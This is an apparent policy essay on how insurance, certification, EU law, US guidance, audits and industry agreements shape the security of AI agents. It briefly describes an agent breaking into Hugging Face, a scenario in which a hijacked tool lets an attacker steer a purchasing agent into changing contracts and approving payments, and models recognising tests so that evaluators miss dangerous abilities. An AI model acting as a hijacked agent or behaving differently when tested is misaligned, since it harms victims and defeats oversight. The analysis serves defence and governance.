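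Theft of a mailbox is more a matter for cyber insurance. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) names MSIG, QBE and Beazley among the insurers that were still revising their policy wording. One question was whether an agent acting on its own counts as an attacker. Stewarts thinks a victim such as Hugging Face could probably still claim, because typical policies cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is behind it. The company whose agent broke in is less likely to be covered, unless the attack fits its policy's definition of a system failure or a professional error.

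A few insurers sell policies written for AI. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million. Cowbell plans to offer a policy to small and medium-sized American businesses from 1 January 2027. It would cover cases where agents exceed their authority, skip a required approval or expose data, including claims by third parties, according to National Law Review.

These sums are small for a large developer. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in 50 million dollars about every six and a half hours. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurers who specialise in AI put those companies' potential liabilities in the tens or hundreds of billions. These insurers benefit from high estimates, but even a tenth of the lowest figure would far exceed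 a 50-million-dollar policy.

A small policy can still be evidence that an outsider has tested the system and risked some money on the result. Insurers could also put pressure on executives. David Sacks, now on the White House's AI task force, suggested that an insurer might deny directors' personal liability cover over a safety problem that staff had reported internally. Directors would then take such reports more seriously, but they would also have a reason to discourage staff from writing them.

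### The AIUC-1 certificate

Fortune reported that AIUC launched in July 2025 with a plan to sell standards, audits and insurance together. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. According to the auditing firm Schellman, AIUC first helps the applicant fix any gaps, then tests the working agent for weaknesses such as prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls. Schellman then checks the applicant's evidence against the standard.

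AIUC issues the certificate and repeats the tests every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, had to go through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and errors to qualify for insurance, according to AiNews' *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*. The applicant is the client and presumably pays for the tests and the audit.

This gives AIUC a conflict of interest. It writes the standard, advises the applicant, tests the agent and decides whether it passes, and it earns more if more companies pass. Insurance is supposed to correct this, because an insurer that certifies a weak agent will have to pay the claims. But AIUC has backing from the Lloyd's of London market, and if other insurers pay most of each claim, AIUC loses less by passing weak agents.

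AIUC-1 is more specific than its main rivals. To reduce invented answers, for example, it requires particular safeguards, such as filters that check an answer against its sources, and a passing score in outside tests. The international standard ISO 42001 doesn't mention the problem. AIUC also revises its standard every quarter, while ISO 42001 may go five years between revisions. This comparison comes from Trout and colleagues, who disclose that three of them work for AIUC. But AIUC-1 has no controls for the company that supplies the underlying model, usually the only company that can retrain the model to resist prompt injection.

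Its founders take Underwriters Laboratories as their precedent. Property insurers set it up in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and its mark became a condition for getting insurance and later part of many building codes. Unlike AI agents, however, electrical appliances don't change after they are tested, and nobody is looking for new ways to make them fail. Quarterly tests can keep up with changes to an agent but will still miss attacks invented between tests.

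### Whether cyber insurance made companies safer

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for insuring agents, and the evidence on whether it improved security is mixed. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues (2019) studied policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators and found that prices mostly started from a customer's size and industry. Some insurers then adjusted the price for the customer's security, but others charged flat rates that ignored it.

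Insurers also learned less from breaches than they could have. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods drew on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. They found that lawyers often ran the response to a breach, and that many told investigators not to put their findings in writing, because victims might obtain a written report and use it in court. The insurer then paid the claim without finding out which safeguard had failed.

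A 2023 study by the broker Marsh McLennan is more encouraging. It compared customers' security questionnaires with their later claims and found that companies that automatically applied secure settings to their computers were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. Careful companies probably do many other things right too, so the settings can't explain the whole difference, but an insurer can still use the correlation to set prices.

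Insurers eventually required some precautions, such as a second proof of identity at log-in, but Trout and colleagues think they did so too late. While insurers were competing for customers, none wanted to lose business by being strict. If they had agreed on minimum standards earlier, they might have limited the surge in ransomware that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021.

Cyber policies pay only 28% of an insured company's loss in the average breach. This serves customers poorly, though it limits moral hazard. No study has established how many breaches these companies would have had without insurance.

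Anaesthesia is a more encouraging example. From the 1970s to the 1990s, deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000. Trout and colleagues credit much of the fall to a project in which insurers pooled their claims and doctors worked out what had gone wrong. Medicine was improving anyway, so the insurers' exact share is uncertain. The comparison with AI agents is also imperfect, because data thefts are easier to overlook than deaths.

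### Compulsory cover and a government backstop

Some proposals would make insurance compulsory, because a company with few assets to lose has little reason to buy it. Under liability alone, a developer worth 100 million dollars would not spend 3 million a year to halve a 1% annual chance of causing 1 billion dollars of harm, because it can lose at most the 100 million it has. If it had to insure against the full billion, the same safeguard would cut its premium by 5 million a year, which is more than the safeguard costs.

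Insurance encourages a developer to install a safeguard only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard works. If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, the developer saves nothing by being careful and has even less reason to install the safeguard than it would without insurance. Compulsory cover could also drive out small companies and volunteers who cannot afford the premium.

Trout therefore opposes a broad requirement for ordinary risks. He prefers a narrow one that would make a few leading developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own together. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators formed a body to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual that backed it gave discounts for good results. A single insurer would not have to relax its standards to win customers, though established companies could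 also use it to keep out newcomers. Trout would bar a developer from using an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else, because this transfers no risk and provides no outside check.

Private insurers cannot absorb the largest losses. Trout and colleagues expect them to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes up to about $50 billion and almost none beyond that. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which halted large building projects and grounded airlines until the US government stepped in. Some people in the industry want a similar government backstop for AI.

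A government backstop creates moral hazard for insurers as well as developers. Suppose a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would cost 60 billion dollars, with the government paying everything above 10 billion. A safeguard that halves the chance is worth 30 million dollars a year to society but only 5 million to the developer and its insurer. They would turn it down if it cost more than 5 million a year, and taxpayers would carry the extra risk.

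A government that refuses to create a backstop may still pay after a disaster, and companies can count on that, so the problem remains. Trout discusses this as "charity hazard". A formal scheme would at least let the government charge developers in advance and charge less to those with better safeguards.

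## Security rules, audits and agreements among rivals

Liability and insurance put a price on harm and leave each company to decide which safeguards are worth buying. A government can instead set a minimum level of security that every seller must meet, or require companies to disclose how secure their products are. Rivals can also agree to be more careful.

### Why a common minimum makes caution cheaper

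In an earlier example, a month of security work would cost a developer 4 million dollars in lost profit and save it 3.6 million in expected losses, so the developer launched at once. Suppose 3 million of that profit would be lost to a rival in the same position. If a law makes both do the work before they sell anything, neither takes customers from the other. The month then costs each of them 1 million, for an expected net gain of 2.6 million each.

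A company may therefore support a rule that forces it to do something it would not do alone. The rule has to bind every competitor that could take its sales, and someone has to check that they all comply.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets a minimum for software and connected devices. Legislators gave two reasons for it in the preamble: products had widespread vulnerabilities and too few security updates, and buyers lacked the information to choose secure ones. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that sells such a product in the EU must, among other things:

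- sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings
- protect the data it stores, for example by encryption, and record relevant activity
- test it regularly and fix vulnerabilities without delay, for at least five years unless people will use it for less time

Several faults in the agents of 2025 and 2026 would probably break these rules, such as browsers months behind on security updates and passwords stored in unencrypted files. An inspector can check for such faults.

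The Act's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is harder to apply to prompt injection, because read literally it might exclude every agent that reads strangers' text. But manufacturers apply the requirement on the basis of a risk assessment, and the European Commission accepted in non-binding guidance of July 2026 that some risk always remains. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of that guidance, explains that a manufacturer must judge the remaining risk against a legal threshold, not against its own costs, commercial strategy or tolerance for risk. If the available measures are not enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose.

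That could greatly change a developer's calculation. A company that rejects CaMeL because customers dislike the lost usefulness could no longer give that as its reason. It might have to adopt such a design, or stop its travel assistant from emailing strangers. But regulators have not yet had to say how much risk from prompt injection is too much, and they could require very little protection.

The act also leaves out many agents. It covers software that people install or otherwise run themselves, along with any remote computing that the manufacturer provides and the product needs in order to work. Applied to agents, this seems to give the following results:

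| Agent | Does the act apply? |
|---|---|
| A browser agent, installed by the user, from the company that trained the model | Yes, including the servers it depends on |
| An installed assistant that uses another company's model | Yes for the assistant, probably not for the other company's servers |
| An agent that people use only through a website | Usually not |
| A free program that a volunteer publishes without making money from it | No |

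The second row matters because a company that rents a model usually cannot retrain it, but must still take care that outside components do not make its product insecure. Browsers also face stricter checks than ordinary software because the act lists them as "important" products. Comet and Atlas are browsers, but a similar agent without its own browser might escape those checks.

Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach 15 million euros or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 2.5% of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 would be 830 million dollars. A one-in-ten chance of a fine that size would have an expected cost of 83 million dollars, more than the 57 million assumed earlier for a month's delay. Authorities can also order recalls and buy products under a false identity to test them.

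Products on sale before December 2027 are exempt from most of the requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. A software update counts as a substantial modification if it changes the product's purpose or significantly changes its security risks. A new model might do either, but Orrick notes that even then the manufacturer does not have to make the whole of an older product comply.

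### The AI Act and agents

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies an AI system mainly by its use. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that books a consultant's hotel would not. According to the European Commission, requirements for high-risk agents start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The original start date was August 2026. Transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI system, started on 2 August 2026, but they do little for security.

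High-risk systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, finds that this duty is broad enough to cover many attacks but that the act's list of vulnerabilities fits agents poorly. It adds that the act's other duties partly make up for this, because providers must assess foreseeable misuse and tell deployers about known conditions that could affect security. This would give deployers some of the test results that most agent developers have not published.

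A general-purpose agent is harder to classify because its owner can use it for almost anything. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines such a system may fall under the high-risk rules, depending on its documentation, so some developers may find it cheaper to rewrite that documentation than to secure their agents.

The act also regulates the underlying models. A model's autonomy and ability to use tools can count towards classifying it as a "systemic risk", and its developer then has to assess and reduce that risk. These rules apply to the companies that can retrain a model, but they concern large-scale harm, so the theft of one person's emails would not qualify.

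Maran, Gealy and Bisconti (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, conclude that some high-risk agents cannot currently comply, because their behaviour drifts over time in ways nobody can trace. They advise providers to begin by listing everything an agent can do, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For the travel assistant, that list would include the strangers whose letters are in the consultant's mailbox. A company that considered only its own losses would leave them out.

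### How a legal minimum can fail

A company can produce the required paperwork and change little else. This risk is greatest when a rule requires a process, such as a risk assessment, and the result is hard to measure. A moderate safety standard for the developer's AI model can also leave the finished product no safer in Tsoy's model, because deployers respond by doing less safety work.

Compliance also favours large companies. If the documents and tests cost 1 million euros, a start-up with 100,000 customers spends 10 euros per customer, while a company with 50 million spends 2 cents. EU legislators exempted unpaid open-source work and waived fines for small firms that miss the first reporting deadline, but small firms must still meet the main requirements.

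For matters the Cyber Resilience Act covers, no EU country may demand more security of a product before it goes on sale than the act does. If the Commission's threshold turns out to be too low, a stricter government can't raise it alone. Foreign developers are less of a problem, since the act applies to anyone who sells in the EU. However, they could release an agent elsewhere first, and Europeans would have to wait for it.

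Car safety gives some reason for optimism. The US road-safety agency estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety features, most of them associated with federal standards, had saved more than 600,000 lives since 1960. But manufacturers would have added some of these features anyway, and seat belts, like electrical appliances, don't face attackers looking for ways around them, as AI agents do.

### Advice without force of law

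On 1 May, the US cyber-security agency CISA (2026) and its five partner agencies released voluntary guidance on agents that is more cautious than EU law. The agencies recommend limiting agents to low-risk tasks, giving them access in stages and widening it only after tests. They also recommend that people, rather than the agent, decide in advance which actions need approval, and that agents be unable to alter the logs of their own actions.

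One of the agencies' scenarios shows why logs and narrow access matter together. A company gives its purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent or could be simplified or dropped instead. Until standards mature, they would put containment and the ability to undo mistakes ahead of efficiency, whereas a company under commercial pressure is likely to put efficiency first.

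Such advice can still change incentives. A security manager can cite it to resist a hasty deployment, a buyer can write it into a contract, and a court may treat it as evidence of what reasonable care requires. But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners begin the document by noting that agents are already increasingly operating in critical infrastructure and defence. Those are not low-risk settings, so many organisations had evidently gone further than the agencies thought wise.

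In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, asked the public how to secure agents, and in February it launched an initiative to develop standards for them. NIST standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The agent standards could help most by giving buyers and courts a common description of a well-secured agent.

### Reporting incidents

One part of the Cyber Resilience Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. This includes products that were on sale before the act. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

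| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | Within a month |

The reports go through a single platform to a national emergency team and the EU's cyber-security agency. Other countries' teams normally receive them too, so one company's report can help protect another company's customers. Manufacturers must also tell the public about vulnerabilities once they have fixed them, which helps buyers compare products.

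The reporting duty covers only part of what is worth knowing. It probably would not have applied to Brave's demonstration of an attack on Comet, because no criminal was known to be using the attack. A company also cannot report a theft it never noticed, so the rule works best when companies keep good logs.

Companies may also hide what they find. In the earlier example, a company would disclose an incident only if the extra penalty for concealment exceeded 40 million dollars. If dollars and euros are treated as equal, the EU's maximum fine exceeds that sum only for companies with more than 1.6 billion in annual turnover, so a start-up with less turnover would still be better off concealing the incident.

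New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, far below the $40 million in the example. The act is about catastrophic harm, so it would not cover ordinary thefts by prompt injection.

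Some evidence suggests that disclosure helps. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) compared American states before and after they required companies to tell customers about data breaches, and found that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. That gain is modest, but mandatory notices cost little, and the estimate leaves out what other companies learned from the notices.

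### Who audits the auditors

An audit can reward a careful developer by showing buyers precautions they cannot check themselves. Whether it does depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants then polluted less.

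Without such safeguards, a certificate can be misleading. Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Untrustworthy sites had the most reason to buy the seal, and the certifier did little to keep them out.

California's AB 1405, as proposed in 2025, would create a state register of AI auditors and let the public report their misconduct. The original version of another California bill, SB 813, would have let approved private bodies certify AI developers, who would then have had a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. Such a defence gives developers a reason to seek certification, but it also means that a lax certifier could leave victims without compensation as well as mislead buyers. If developers can choose among certifiers, each certifier also has a reason to be lenient.

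Even an honest auditor has trouble measuring an agent's security. The six agencies warn that the limits of current tests make reliable validation of agents "nearly impossible". In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

An auditor can check the arrangements around a model more easily than the model itself. Existing methods are enough to find out whether a travel assistant can email strangers, whether a sandbox has a path to the internet, or whether anyone watches the monitors. These checks could have found the faults behind the break-ins of July 2026 if the auditor had been allowed to inspect the developer's own tests as well as its finished product.

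### Governments as customers

A government can also demand more as a buyer than as a regulator. The European Union lets any public or private buyer set stricter requirements for its own purchases, and asks member states to consider security when they buy. A developer that wants a contract with such a buyer has to build the required safeguard, and giving it to other customers may then cost little.

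In the mid-1980s, the US government ordered about 5,000 Ford cars with airbags for its own fleet, years before airbags became compulsory. A federal policy on computer security was less successful. Issued in 1987, it called for government computers with several users to meet a security rating named C2 by 1992. The policy rewarded security features, but when Microsoft obtained the rating for a version of Windows NT in 1995, it covered only a computer that was not connected to a network, which few offices would have wanted.

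A buyer of agents could make the same mistake by accepting results from a model tested without its tools. A developer might also sell a secure version to governments and a less secure one to everyone else, particularly if the safeguard makes the agent less useful.

### Agreements among rivals

Companies can agree to take security precautions without waiting for a law. The two developers in the example could both promise to spend the extra month on security. The table shows what one of them gains or loses in each case, in millions of dollars, compared with both launching immediately.

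| | The rival waits | The rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| The developer waits | +2.6 | −0.4 |
| The developer launches | +3.0 | 0 |

Both do well if both wait, but the developer gains another 0.4 million by launching, whatever the rival does. A promise to wait is therefore not enough if they face the decision only once. If they face it with every release, cheating gains 0.4 million now but may cost 2.6 million on each later release, once the rival stops cooperating. The agreement can then hold, provided each can see what the other is doing. It breaks down more easily when one early release might win the market for good, as in the race models. An outsider that takes the same sales from both would also leave each with a loss of 0.4 million.

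In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed steps that address these weaknesses. Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories, where they could detect cheating. Companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally, which could bring in foreign rivals. Many of his employees had already asked for such coordination in their open letter that summer.

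The easiest step, committing to the evaluators, got the most support. Anthropic did so without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, the news agency ANI reported. The companies agreed less on a common pace. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied three days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. The table shows a possible reason one large company's refusal matters so much.

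On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that they promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It also sets no common pace for releases, so it does more to make security visible than to remove the advantage of launching first. A company that falsely told customers it was keeping such a promise might still face a deception case.

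Voluntary schemes have a mixed record. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members of Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry set up after the Bhopal disaster, reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it. The programme had no real penalties at the time, so a poor performer could join to help its reputation. The American nuclear industry's inspections worked better, but its members knew that one accident could close all their plants, and insurers and regulators backed the inspectors. AI companies do not share one another's losses to that degree.

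### The obstacle of competition law

An agreement among rivals to delay products can look like a cartel, because customers get less and have fewer sellers to choose from. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a claim by an engineers' association that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

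The suspicion has some basis. In 1969 the US government accused the largest carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. In Tsoy's model, too, a cartel of deployers invests less in safety than competing deployers do. If AI companies meet to discuss how much security is enough, they may agree on less than some would have provided alone.

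Competition law allows some agreements that benefit the public. In 1999 the European Commission permitted washing-machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, because buyers would save on electricity and the makers still competed on everything else. A narrow agreement on agents, such as one not to ship browser agents without current security updates, might pass a similar test. A joint halt to new models would be much harder to defend.

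Companies can lower the legal risk by making separate promises, as Anthropic and OpenAI did on evaluators. They can also share information about attacks, which American authorities said in 2014 was unlikely to raise competition concerns if companies did it properly. For companies that want to delay releases together, the safest course is to ask a legislature to require the delay, which would also bind companies that would not sign an agreement.

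### Building the capacity to respond

The Foundation for American Innovation proposes that governments and companies prepare to handle failures instead of banning risky experiments. Rules and agreements do not restrain criminals who build their own agents. These criminals will not publish a report on their methods, as OpenAI did, so defenders will be able to rely only on the institutions they have already built.

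This capacity requires someone at each developer to answer the phone at night, emergency teams that know whom to call, and a tested way for companies to stop an agent, cancel its credentials and return to an earlier version. In July 2026, Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI worked it out.

How much an emergency response can save depends on the kind of harm. Suppose an incident has a 10% chance of happening and would do $300 million of damage, for an expected loss of $30 million. A safeguard that halves the chance would save an expected $15 million, as would an emergency team that halves the damage. But if four-fifths of the damage is done before anyone notices, as may happen when an agent leaks private files, even a team that prevents all the remaining damage would save only $6 million.

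Incident response is therefore a poor substitute for restrictions on agents that handle secrets. It also depends on rules that require companies to report incidents, because emergency teams need those reports and few companies will volunteer one that might lead to a lawsuit.

The case against strict rules is stronger when nobody knows which rules work. Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma in which governments may entrench ineffective measures by acting too early or leave people exposed by waiting for firm evidence. The EU's first full review of the Cyber Resilience Act is not due until December 2030, three years after its main requirements begin, and agents will have changed a great deal by then. A duty to install security updates will probably still make sense, but a required score on one set of prompt injections may be useless within months.
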